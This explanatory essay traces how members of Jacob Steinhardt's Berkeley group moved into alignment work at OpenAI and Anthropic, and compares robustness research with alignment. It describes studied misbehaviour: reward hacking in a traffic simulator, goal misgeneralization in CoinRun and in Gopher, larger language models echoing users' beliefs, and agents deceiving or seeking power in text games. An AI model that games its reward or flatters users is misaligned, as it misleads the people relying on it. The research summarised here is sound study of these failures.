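# Alumni of Jacob Steinhardt's Berkeley group in alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic

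## The Berkeley group and where its students went

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and to catch cases where they do not. Much of this work is done at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Several of these researchers came from Jacob Steinhardt's machine learning group at the University of California, Berkeley. "The Berkeley group" here means Steinhardt's doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and close student collaborators from 2019 on. The group became known around 2020 for testing models on data unlike their training data, and for building test sets that other researchers adopted. Its members include Collin Burns, who went to OpenAI and later to Anthropic, and Erik Jones, who went to Anthropic.

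### Jacob Steinhardt and the group's research

Steinhardt studied at MIT, earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford under Percy Liang, and worked at OpenAI before coming to Berkeley in 2019. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025) lists him as a research scientist at OpenAI, while LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt* lists him as a postdoc there. He also worked for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds AI safety research, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*.

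Steinhardt therefore had ties to OpenAI before his students did, and the contact continued. In 2021 he and his student Dan Hendrycks wrote a research agenda with Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI. When an idea appears first in a Berkeley paper and later in a lab's paper, a student may have brought it to the lab, but it may also have come out of a conversation with the lab's staff years earlier.

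That agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), divides the field into four problems: withstanding hazards (robustness), identifying them (monitoring), steering machine learning systems (alignment), and reducing the hazards of deployment. The group worked on both robustness and alignment. The Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* gives his main aim as making machine learning systems reliable and aligned with human values, which includes work on robustness, security and reward specification (stating the goal that a system should pursue). It also mentions the macroeconomics of machine learning systems. Schmidt Sciences, which made Steinhardt a fellow in 2023, adds interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated goal by doing something its designers did not want.

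The fellowship project aimed more specifically to build AI systems that discover and explain important facts about the behaviour of other AI systems, along with ways to check those explanations without trusting the systems that produced them. Steinhardt took up similar work outside the university in October 2024 with the launch of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that develops open-source tools for examining frontier models. He is a co-founder and the chief executive of Transluce, and he kept his Berkeley group. One of the lab's early products, Monitor, lets users inspect and steer a language model's internal computations, with AI doing part of the analysis. Transluce also works with companies and governments on public standards for deploying AI.

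### The basic terms of robustness research

Suppose a phone app is trained on 10,000 photographs, all taken in sunshine, to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. It gets 95 out of 100 right on new sunny photographs, but only 60 out of 100 when a forager uses it in the woods at dusk.

The change from sunny pictures to dim ones is a *distribution shift*: a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. (A distribution, in statistics, is the pattern that governs which examples turn up and how often.) *Robustness* is how well the model's performance holds up under such a shift. If P stands for the sunny distribution and Q for the dim one, the app's loss of accuracy is

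accuracy(P) − accuracy(Q) = 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35.

A small drop in accuracy does not by itself show that an app is robust. An app that guessed by tossing a coin would score about 0.5 in any light, with no drop, so researchers also look at accuracy under Q. Robustness also covers deliberate attacks, such as retouching a photograph of a poisonous mushroom until the app classifies it as edible.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The 100 sunny photographs and their correct answers would make a benchmark, but a developer who relied on it would see a score of 95 and no sign of trouble. An *out-of-distribution test* uses data chosen to differ from the training data. The developer could test the model on 100 photographs of mushrooms taken at dusk and find the weakness before a forager does.

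The Berkeley group built tests of this kind on a larger scale. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) introduced ImageNet-A, a harder counterpart to the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Its images are real and unaltered, and were selected with a filter meant to limit spurious cues, features that happen to accompany the right answer without being part of it. In the mushroom example, a mown lawn in the background might be one. Because the pictures were chosen for a model's failures on them, that model's low score is uninformative. But models that played no part in the selection also did badly on the same pictures, which points to weaknesses that the models share.

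The models in these examples all output a single label, but the group was also interested in models that produce something more complex, such as a sentence or a computer program. *early 2022 paper round up part 2*, a review of the group's work, argued that robustness matters most for these complex outputs. A bad program can do far more damage than a bad label, and some failures, including when a model pursues the wrong objective in a new situation, appear only in these settings. This argument brings robustness research closer to the concerns of people who work on language models.

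### Members and their later employers

A completed thesis with a named adviser is the best evidence of membership in the group, followed by fellowship pages and personal pages. A shared paper is weaker evidence because large collaborations include people from many groups. Compiled lists need checking. For example, *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), a list of Berkeley theses on odbms.org, includes one dissertation twice and names a different adviser for Josh Kang, a graduate from another group, than Berkeley's own showcase does.

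Steinhardt chaired the committee for Dan Hendrycks's 2022 dissertation, *Machine Learning Safety*, with Dawn Song as co-chair. Hendrycks's later biographical note, *ML Safety*, lists both as his advisers and gives his next post as director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. He is a prominent alumnus who did not join a frontier lab, although an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, billed him as an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI.

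Alexander Pan joined a lab, xAI, and writes on a personal page of working on safety there while finishing the doctorate. The Future of Life Institute's page *Alexander Pan* lists a fellowship in its class of 2022, with Steinhardt as adviser, for research on alignment, adversarial robustness and anomaly detection. Pan's 2026 dissertation, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, covers how harmful side effects arise when an AI agent acts in a feedback loop with the world, how often agents deceive or seek power in text-based games, and how to read a model's tendencies from its internal activity. Its main subject is no longer robustness in the narrow sense of the mushroom example.

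Alexander Wei had three advisers: Nika Haghtalab, Michael Jordan and Steinhardt, according to Meta's 2022 fellowship page, *Alexander Wei*. Wei described interests where algorithms, economics and machine learning meet, and the computer science bibliography dblp dates the Berkeley thesis to 2023. Wei then went to OpenAI and worked on the model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is Wei's best-known work there, and it is on reasoning rather than alignment. Wei told Scientific American that the team wanted general-purpose methods and used mathematics as a proving ground because people can agree on whether a proof is correct.

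Erik Jones studied robustness as a doctoral student under Steinhardt, according to the Future of Life Institute's fellowship page, *Erik Jones*. He was studying how tasks with structured outputs create new robustness problems, the same concern as in the 2022 round-up. By April 2025 he was a researcher at Anthropic, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Erik Jones* (2025). That year he published both with Steinhardt and, on rare model behaviours, with Anthropic researchers including Jan Leike and Jared Kaplan (dblp, *Erik Jones*). The fellowship page shows that Jones enrolled for a doctorate, but not whether or when he completed it.

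The evidence is weaker for Ruiqi Zhong, who later worked with Anthropic researchers and then went to Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company. ML Anthology's *Steinhardt, Jacob* lists Zhong as one of Steinhardt's co-authors. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) gives Zhong the same affiliation as Pan, who was at Berkeley, which suggests that Zhong was there too. Shared papers and a shared university make Zhong a close collaborator but do not prove that Steinhardt was Zhong's adviser.

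Burns is also connected to the group through papers. On his personal page, he lists three with Steinhardt, published between 2021 and 2023, but no adviser or degree. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, reported that he started at Anthropic in December 2024, citing his LinkedIn profile.

| Person | Tie to the group | Later employer | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collin Burns | Three papers with Steinhardt | OpenAI, then Anthropic, then a few days at a federal AI center | Anthropic from December 2024; federal center in April 2026 | Burns; MeriTalk |
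| Erik Jones | Doctoral student of Steinhardt | Anthropic | Fellowship 2022; at Anthropic by April 2025 | Future of Life Institute; Singapore Conference on AI |
| Ruiqi Zhong | Co-author of Steinhardt, apparently at Berkeley | Thinking Machines Lab | Apparently at Berkeley in 2024 | ML Anthology and Anwar and colleagues, for the tie only |
| Alexander Pan | Doctorate under Steinhardt | xAI | Dissertation 2026; at xAI before finishing | *Ph.D. Dissertations*; Pan |
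| Dan Hendrycks | Doctorate under Steinhardt and Song | Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit | Dissertation 2022 | Hendrycks; Hendrycks |
| Alexander Wei | Doctorate under Haghtalab, Jordan and Steinhardt | OpenAI | Thesis 2023 | Meta; dblp; Scientific American |

Two other researchers stand close to this circle but do not belong in a list of its doctoral alumni:

- Saurav Kadavath was one of the eight authors of MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, along with Hendrycks, Burns and Steinhardt. The shared paper shows a collaboration and nothing about a doctorate.
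- Jiaxin Wen is a current doctoral candidate at Berkeley, so not an alumnus of any group there. MATS's *Jiaxin Wen*, a page from a research training programme, names Akbir Khan, Ethan Perez and Buck Shlegeris as his mentors in 2024. They were mentors in that programme, and who advises him at Berkeley remains unclear.

Three of the six people in the table, Burns, Jones and Wei, have well-documented jobs at OpenAI or Anthropic. The sample is so small that, even if it were a random draw from everyone who ever worked with Steinhardt, it would be statistically compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 88 percent. It is also not random, because these six are in the table due to later careers that made them visible, and a former member who went into teaching would be easy to miss. Yang, for example, worked with Steinhardt at Berkeley and then began a doctorate in statistics at Stanford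 in 2022.

Graduates of other Berkeley groups also move to frontier labs. Berkeley's AI research lab, BAIR (2026), presented 37 of that year's doctoral graduates in a showcase, none of them advised by Steinhardt. Hanlin Zhu was going to OpenAI, Lisa Dunlap to Anthropic, Niklas Lauffer to Google DeepMind, Xiuyu Li to xAI and Long Lian to Thinking Machines Lab. Because the labs hire widely from Berkeley, a job at one of them is weak evidence that a particular professor's training led to it. A handful of careers can show who moved from the group to the labs, but finding out whether an idea moved with them requires comparing their research before and after.

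### Collin Burns

Burns allows the fullest comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic because he published with Steinhardt and then worked at both companies. Earlier, in 2015, he had set the official world record for solving a Rubik's Cube, at 5.25 seconds. At Berkeley he helped build two of the group's benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. He and Haotian Ye then jointly led a paper on finding out what a language model represents as true. At OpenAI he was a primary contributor to the Superalignment team's first large paper. He joined Anthropic in December 2024 as a member of its technical staff.

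In April 2026 the US Department of Commerce chose Burns to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier AI models for the federal government. The department had created the center as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Burns lost the post within days, and accounts differ on how.

*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the department's version, in which Commerce selected Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, while Burns was still going through onboarding. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Anonymous sources gave The Washington Post a different account, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026).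 They said Burns started work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. MeriTalk, also relaying the Post, wrote that the White House acted after realizing where he had worked.

The versions are easy to reconcile on timing, because a new director can still be onboarding on the fourth day. An earlier text of Mitchell's article, since corrected, said Burns was leaving the center, which implies that he had already arrived. The versions differ mainly on who made the decision and why. Commerce gave no reason, but the Post's anonymous sources gave one that the circumstances make plausible. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the two sides were in a legal battle.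 It is harder to believe that nobody in the government knew about a job listed on Burns's LinkedIn profile. Perhaps Commerce knew and the White House found out late, though neither account establishes this.

In an August letter released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify the removal. Khanna wrote that the government had "ousted" Burns four days into his tenure and that many people blamed its hostility toward Anthropic. The letter adds little independent evidence because it relies on press coverage, including the Post's article.

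Fall also left quickly, resigning in July after three months, the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, took over as acting head. In November the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

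## Three views of what the alumni carried into the labs

There are at least three views of how the group influenced the labs. On the *continuity* view, aligning an advanced model depends largely on how it generalizes to situations unlike its training, so the Berkeley group's robustness research was early alignment research. On the *separate-origin* view, the labs' questions came from Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others, who asked how people can supervise systems they cannot fully judge and how to find out what such systems know, so the alumni brought skills rather than the agenda. On the *benchmark* view, the group's test sets had the most influence, and they mainly measured models' capabilities and sped up their development. These views overlap, and each could be right about some alumni but not others.

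### Continuity: robustness as early alignment research

Steinhardt came to study distribution shift by asking what makes software dependable. On a page from his doctoral years at Stanford, he described his aim of giving machine learning models "contracts", formal guarantees that hold across many input distributions, so that users can rely on a model without knowing what data it was trained on. The contract for most models is much weaker, because they work as expected only if there is no distribution shift, and nobody can rule out a shift by looking at a single input.

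He connected this to alignment in a podcast interview from around 2021, Imbue's *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*. A model may learn what people want in the many situations developers show it, but what it learned may not hold in new ones. Its knowledge of the physical world has the same weakness, but new observations keep coming in to correct that knowledge. Steinhardt worried that "you might not be able to get lots of feedback on human values", especially if a system is smarter than people or acts too fast for them to respond.

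A survey of the field, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, also lists Steinhardt's lab under distribution shift. On the Future of Life Institute's page *Jacob Noah Steinhardt*, he names robustness first among his projects relevant to existential safety. The historical claim that the group's robustness research was already alignment research goes further than any of these statements. It is an inference based mainly on two research agendas.

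Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagined a robot that cleans offices and described five ways in which it could cause accidents. Steinhardt was one of the six authors, along with Christiano, John Schulman of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. They grouped the five problems by where the fault lies:

- The designers choose the wrong objective. The robot knocks over a vase because nothing penalizes it for doing so (*negative side effects*), or covers up a mess so that it no longer sees one (*reward hacking*).
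- The designers know the right objective but cannot afford to check it often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, and it cannot ask about every object (*scalable oversight*).
- The objective is right but the learning goes wrong. The robot tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (*unsafe exploration*), or uses harsh chemicals in an office because they worked on factory floors (*distributional shift*).

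For distributional shift, the authors wrote p₀ for the distribution of the training data and p* for that of the data in use. They wanted a model that often performs well on p* and that can tell when it is performing badly. One approach assumes that only the inputs x change, while the right answer y for a given input stays the same:

p₀(y | x) = p*(y | x).

Developers can then give each training example the weight p*(x)/p₀(x). Suppose that dusk photographs make up 10 percent of the mushroom app's training set but 50 percent of what foragers take. Each dusk photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each sunny one 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If the training set contains no dusk photographs, weighting can't help. The authors also warned that nobody can test the assumption, so a model that relies on it may fail without any sign of trouble.

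In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Steinhardt and future lab leaders treated distribution shift as a safety problem. This weakens the case that the alumni brought the idea to the labs, because Amodei, Olah and Schulman co-wrote the paper three years before Steinhardt started at Berkeley.

Hendrycks and colleagues linked robustness more closely to alignment in 2021. Under robustness, they called for work on "competent errors", in which an agent skilfully carries out the wrong routine. Their example is a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight with a credit card but picks the wrong destination. They also argued that robustness would help against proxy gaming, the exploitation of flaws in a stand-in for what people want. A neural network that scores another system's behaviour has to withstand attack, because training pushes that system towards whatever the scorer overrates,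 much as an attacker searches for a picture that fools a classifier. They concluded by warning that rare events could lead systems to pursue incorrect goals even if the designers had found aligned objectives.

Burns and Leo Gao, later one of Burns's co-authors at OpenAI, both gave feedback on this agenda, according to its acknowledgements. They therefore knew the argument, whether or not it influenced them.

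The same agenda contains evidence against a simple version of the continuity view. It gives alignment its own chapter, and in a rough ranking of importance it gives both robustness problems two marks out of three, but gives three each to proxy gaming and value learning (working out what people care about).

Distribution shift covers only part of what Steinhardt means by alignment. *Aligning Massive Models* (Steinhardt, 2023), a talk at OpenAI, concentrated instead on reward hacking and on behaviours that emerge only as models grow. In one example, researchers trained a self-driving car in a traffic simulator to maximize the average speed of all the cars. With a small neural network, the car learned to merge smoothly onto the highway, but with a larger one it learned to block the on-ramp so that traffic already on the highway could move fast. This happened because the reward was badly chosen.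 The designers wanted short journeys but had asked for high average speed.

### Separate origin: supervision and latent knowledge

The 2016 list included scalable oversight as a separate problem. Amodei and colleagues took much of their discussion from an informal essay by one of them. Ideally, a developer would train the cleaning robot on how happy its user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. In practice there is only time for quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. Amodei and colleagues suggested experiments in which an agent sees its true reward on a random 10 percent of its attempts and has to learn which easily observed signals predict the reward on the rest.

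The best conceptual reason for treating oversight and distribution shift as separate problems is that oversight can be difficult even when the environment doesn't change. The robot could train and work in the same office rooms, and its user would still lack the time to check it.

The documentary evidence comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns's first large paper at OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied whether a weak model's labels can bring out a stronger model's abilities. They credited Christiano and colleagues with the problem of Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), how to get a superhuman model to reveal what it knows, even under worst-case assumptions. They presented their own setup as a general way to run experiments on problems like ELK. On scalable oversight, they cited 2018 proposals by Christiano and by Leike, a co-author of the paper. Those proposals are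 older than the Berkeley group.

The claim that the alumni brought only skills is harder to support. Before joining OpenAI, Burns had worked at Berkeley on Contrast-Consistent Search, a method for finding what a model represents as true without using labels. Burns and colleagues listed it among the experimental work on ELK, so he was already working on that question, though Christiano may have framed it.

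### Goal misgeneralization

Another argument for separating alignment from robustness is that they involve different kinds of failure. A model can stay competent in new situations while pursuing the wrong goal, which researchers call *goal misgeneralization*.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated goal misgeneralization with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, their agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but in training, reaching the coin had always meant running to the right, which was apparently easier to learn.

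To define the failure precisely, the researchers distinguished the reward R that the designers intended from a different reward R′ that the agent appears to pursue. They then compared two explanations of the agent's path through a level, τ. In the first, the path comes from an agent that pursues some reward, which gives the path the probability

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R),

where η_agt(R) is the prior probability of each possible reward R. In the second, the path comes from a "device", a policy that does not optimize anything, and a similar sum over possible devices gives p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is, on average, greater than p_dev(τ). An agent that gets stuck against a wall also earns little, but a simple device explains its path well, so it has suffered a failure of capability.

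Language models can fail in this way too. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten examples of arithmetic problems with two unknown numbers, in which the computer asks the user for each missing value. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. It could still do the arithmetic and question the user, but it behaved as if it had to ask something first. Their definition concerns only behaviour and does not require a model to represent a goal or want anything.

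Competence can make this kind of failure worse. In another example from the same paper, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and losing points, whereas standing still would usually have scored about zero.

A robustness score alone can hide the difference between the two failures. Suppose one agent gets stuck in 40 of 100 new levels, while another finishes all 100 but runs past the coin in 40. Both collect 60 coins. Better obstacle avoidance would help the first agent but not the second. It could even do harm, according to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), because if an agent plans with a faulty model of what is valuable, a better model of how the world works makes it more competent at pursuing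 the wrong thing.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still draws this distinction. It reuses the coin example and describes two general ways in which maximizing reward could produce misaligned agents: goal misgeneralization and goals that the designers specified badly.

None of this clearly favours a separate origin. Shah and colleagues called goal misgeneralization "a specific form of robustness failure", and Langosco and colleagues called it "objective robustness failure" in an earlier version of their paper. Langosco and colleagues also cited the 2021 Berkeley agenda and a 2022 paper by Alexander Pan and others when explaining why the problem matters. A supporter of continuity can accept all these experiments and reply that robustness research had to expand to include goals.

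The concept of distributional shift did have to expand. In the 2016 agenda, it was a problem for systems that would behave correctly if their beliefs were perfect. An agent whose goal is to run right will ignore the coin even if it knows exactly where the coin is. The experiments are therefore good evidence that preserving a model's skills is a different task from preserving its goals. They cannot show who gave the labs their questions, which would take historical evidence.

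### Benchmarks as the main inheritance

No one is an obvious spokesperson for the benchmark view, so the case for it has to come from Steinhardt's remarks and from how researchers use the tests. Steinhardt told Imbue that he was interested in measuring progress in AI capabilities, and gave the example of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. He also said that the makers of a dataset depend on other researchers finding it interesting enough to "climb", meaning to compete for higher scores. A mathematics or law benchmark that succeeds in this way gives developers a target for making models more capable.

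Steinhardt's reaction to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, adds to this case. He had started working on robustness partly because models did badly on unfamiliar data, and he was surprised by how well GPT-3 generalized. Large amounts of data seemed to have overcome much of the problem. If the labs gained robustness mainly by training on more data, they may have needed the group's tests more than its methods. Steinhardt added that GPT-3's ability to generalize might break down under strange shifts that the training data do not capture.

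His reason for measuring capabilities was still related to safety. He compared it to recording global temperatures, which gave people a way to understand extreme weather when it came. Capabilities that improve smoothly are predictable, and he thought people should worry more about sudden jumps.

Besides its capability tests, the group built a dataset of everyday moral judgments, in work led by Burns and Hendrycks. Burns and colleagues later used parts of it, along with the MATH benchmark, in their alignment experiments at OpenAI. This links Berkeley directly to a lab, but it is weak evidence of personal influence because anyone can download a public dataset. Steinhardt gave most of the credit for the datasets to Hendrycks, who joined neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Steinhardt expected that he would probably stop collecting datasets once Hendrycks graduated.

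### What would decide between the views

The disagreement comes down to three cruxes, questions whose answers should change which view a person holds.

| Crux | Evidence for continuity | Evidence for a separate origin | Evidence for the benchmark view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do lab papers pose their problems as distribution shift? | The difficulty in their experiments comes from a gap between training data and data in use | The difficulty would remain if both came from the same distribution | The papers use the group's test sets but not its questions |
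| Do robustness methods solve those problems or only describe them? | A method built for distribution shift improves results in alignment experiments | Such methods fail where methods built for oversight or elicitation succeed | Labs rarely use the methods but regularly report benchmark scores |
| Do benchmark gains track safety? | Among equally capable models, higher scores predict better behaviour in new situations | Little either way | Scores rise with general capability and predict nothing further |

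The central difficulty in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* is unreliable labels, although its title suits the continuity view. If a beginner labels the sunny mushroom photographs and gets 20 in 100 wrong, the app may learn those mistakes even if the developer trains and tests it only on sunny pictures. The paper's authors hoped that a strong model already has the relevant knowledge, so that the weak supervisor need only "elicit what the strong model already knows".

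The paper discusses robustness as one of seven related research areas, and an appendix studies a real distribution shift, from easy training problems to hard test problems. It also distinguishes its approach from scalable oversight, which tries to improve human supervision, whereas the paper aims for models that generalize beyond that supervision. On balance, the paper supports a separate origin, though it borrows from both traditions. If other lab papers, with or without Berkeley alumni among their authors, all pose their problems in the same way, the alumni probably did not introduce that framing.

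The evidence on methods is also mixed. Burns and colleagues tried a technique from robustness research that trains a simple classifier on top of a frozen model before adjusting the whole model, to preserve what it has already learned. They also tried averaging the model's weights over the course of training, which earlier work had found useful under distribution shift. Neither improved on ordinary training, though the researchers had not fully tuned either method and thought that more thorough work might get much better results. They had more success with an added training term that rewards the strong model for confident predictions. This term resembles techniques from research on noisy labels and on adapting models to new domains, so its success gives the continuity view some support.

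Robustness methods have done better against goal misgeneralization, at least in a video game. Langosco and colleagues used a standard remedy, more varied training data, and greatly improved their agent's behaviour by placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels. The game already generated varied levels automatically, but this had not helped while the coin stayed in one place. The researchers had to know which feature to vary, and that is much harder to know when the goal is a human value than when it is a coin.

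Later researchers tried to do without that knowledge. *CoinRun* (2023), named after the game, describes an agent that learned to seek the coin after further training on the changed levels, without reward information from them. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tests whether an agent can recognize an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert for help, a response already suggested in the 2016 agenda. An agent that has learned to ignore coins may not recognize a moved coin as unfamiliar, which could keep it from asking for help.

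A rising score on a safety benchmark may only show that models have become more capable in general, and researchers have since measured how closely safety scores track general capability. Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. They said they would focus on cases where greater capability can be expected to make systems less safe, or where safety problems are likely to get harder for other reasons. Steinhardt gave an example in 2023, when he described how language models above roughly 10 billion parameters became more likely to tell users what the users already seemed to believe. Larger models would do worse on a test of this tendency unless developers addressed it, so an improvement would be hard to attribute to capability alone.

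## The group's early experiments on distribution shift

Between 2019 and 2021, most of the group's robustness experiments were on image classifiers, models that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. The researchers trained a classifier or took an existing one, then compared its accuracy on pictures like those in its training set with its accuracy on pictures unlike them.

### How the experiments worked

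Researchers can get unfamiliar pictures by collecting new ones or by altering existing ones, for example by adding fog or blur. Alterations are easy to make and control, but simulated fog may not affect a classifier the same way real fog does. New photographs are more realistic, but they may differ from the old ones in several ways at once, which makes a drop in accuracy harder to explain.

The standard test with altered pictures was ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks built without Steinhardt. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation pictures, each at five levels of severity. They discouraged researchers from training on these corruptions, partly because earlier work had found that training a network on one type of blur does not prepare it for others. They supplied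 four extra corruptions, including simulated splashes of mud on the lens, for developers to tune their methods on.

Fog hides more of a picture than a change in brightness does, so the raw error rates are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. For each corruption c, with s running over the five severities, the score is

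CE(c) = Σ_s error of the model / Σ_s error of AlexNet.

The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE, and AlexNet's mCE is 100 percent. ResNet-50, a newer network that most of the experiments below use, scored 76.7. But ResNet-50 was also better on clean pictures, with an error rate of 23.9 percent against AlexNet's 43.5. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the errors that the corruptions added, ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet, so years of progress in accuracy had barely changed robustness itself.

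### Tests hidden from the designer

A developer who knows what a test contains can prepare a model for that test alone. Kang, Sun and colleagues, including Hendrycks, Steinhardt and Tom Brown of OpenAI, studied this problem in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). They used adversarial attacks, which are alterations that an attacker computes to make a classifier fail. They defined an unforeseen attack as one "unknown to the defense designer" and reserved six attacks for testing only, including artificial snow and fog placed where they would do the most damage.

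The usual defence was to train a network on images altered by an attack that could change each pixel by up to a fixed amount. Kang and colleagues scored networks on a scale where 100 means doing as well as networks trained against the attack being tested. Raising the limit on pixel changes in training from 4 to 16 improved a network's score against the familiar attack from 72.1 to 89.1. But its average score against six unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5, a decline that testing only the familiar attack would have missed.

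ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs chosen because models misclassify them, exposed a similar weakness. For its dragonfly class, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 photographs and discarded those that ResNet-50 networks recognized, which left 8,925. They filtered these for variety, leaving 1,452, and picked 80 by hand. A newly trained ResNet-50 classified about 2 percent of the final dataset correctly, while the researchers estimated that people would get about 90 percent right. Training on pictures repainted in the style of artworks had greatly improved robustness to synthetic corruptions, but it raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 percentage points.

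A separate team based mainly at Berkeley pointed out a drawback of selecting pictures by one model's mistakes. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found that among networks more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A. On newly collected test sets without such a filter, the initial drop in accuracy was smaller, but later models reduced it more slowly. A low score on ImageNet-A was therefore good evidence that the models of 2019 had a weakness, but weaker evidence that the weakness would last.

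### *The Many Faces of Robustness*

The group's broadest comparison came in 2020, when Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, introduced four new test sets and tried several families of methods on them. Steinhardt was an author, as was Saurav Kadavath, who also worked on MATH. The test sets were:

- *ImageNet-R*: 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. The makers of ImageNet had told annotators to leave such pictures out.
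- *StreetView StoreFronts*: pictures of shopfronts, to be sorted into 20 types of business. The training pictures came from the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019, all from a new camera system. Each test changed only the year, the camera or the country, with France as the new country.
- *DeepFashion Remixed*: photographs of clothes, with eight tests that varied the size of the garment, how much of it was hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom.
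- *Real Blurry Images*: 1,000 blurry photographs, collected to check whether the simulated blur in ImageNet-C was a good guide to real blur.

The researchers tried larger networks, pretraining on more data, and self-attention, which helps a network relate distant parts of a picture. They also tried data augmentation, which adds distorted copies of the training pictures. One existing technique, AugMix, mixes simple operations such as shifting a picture and reducing its range of colours. The researchers also developed their own technique, DeepAugment, which passes each picture through a second network built to compress or enlarge images. Randomly changing the second network's weights and internal signals produces strange but recognizable pictures.

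DeepAugment's results depend heavily on the choice of test. The table gives error rates in percent for an ordinary ResNet-50 and for one trained with DeepAugment.

| Test | Training | Familiar pictures | Shifted pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | Ordinary | 7.9 | 63.9 | 56.0 |
| ImageNet-R | DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 50.3 |
| French shopfronts | Ordinary | 27.2 | 56.7 | 29.5 |
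| French shopfronts | DeepAugment | 30.5 | 59.1 | 28.6 |

DeepAugment cut the error rate on artistic renditions from 63.9 to 57.8 percent, but raised it on French shopfronts from 56.7 to 59.1 percent. The gap between familiar and shifted pictures shrank in both tests, though in the French one only because DeepAugment did even more harm on North American shopfronts. Adversarial training was a more extreme case because it made a ResNet-50 much worse at ordinary photographs. Among the ResNet-50 networks, that one had the smallest gap on ImageNet-R, 43.5 points, but also the highest error rate, 68.6 percent.

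The next table compares more of the methods. The first three columns of numbers are error rates, so lower is better. The clothing column is an average precision score over the eight shifted tests, so higher is better.

| Method | Artistic renditions | Real blur | French shopfronts | Shifted clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 63.9 | 58.7 | 56.7 | 55.1 |
| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 58.7 | 54.3 | not tested | 57.1 |
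| Pretraining on ten times the data | 62.8 | 54.8 | not tested | 58.3 |
| Style transfer | 58.5 | 56.7 | 59.3 | 57.1 |
| AugMix | 58.9 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 57.3 |
| DeepAugment | 57.8 | 54.2 | 59.1 | 56.3 |

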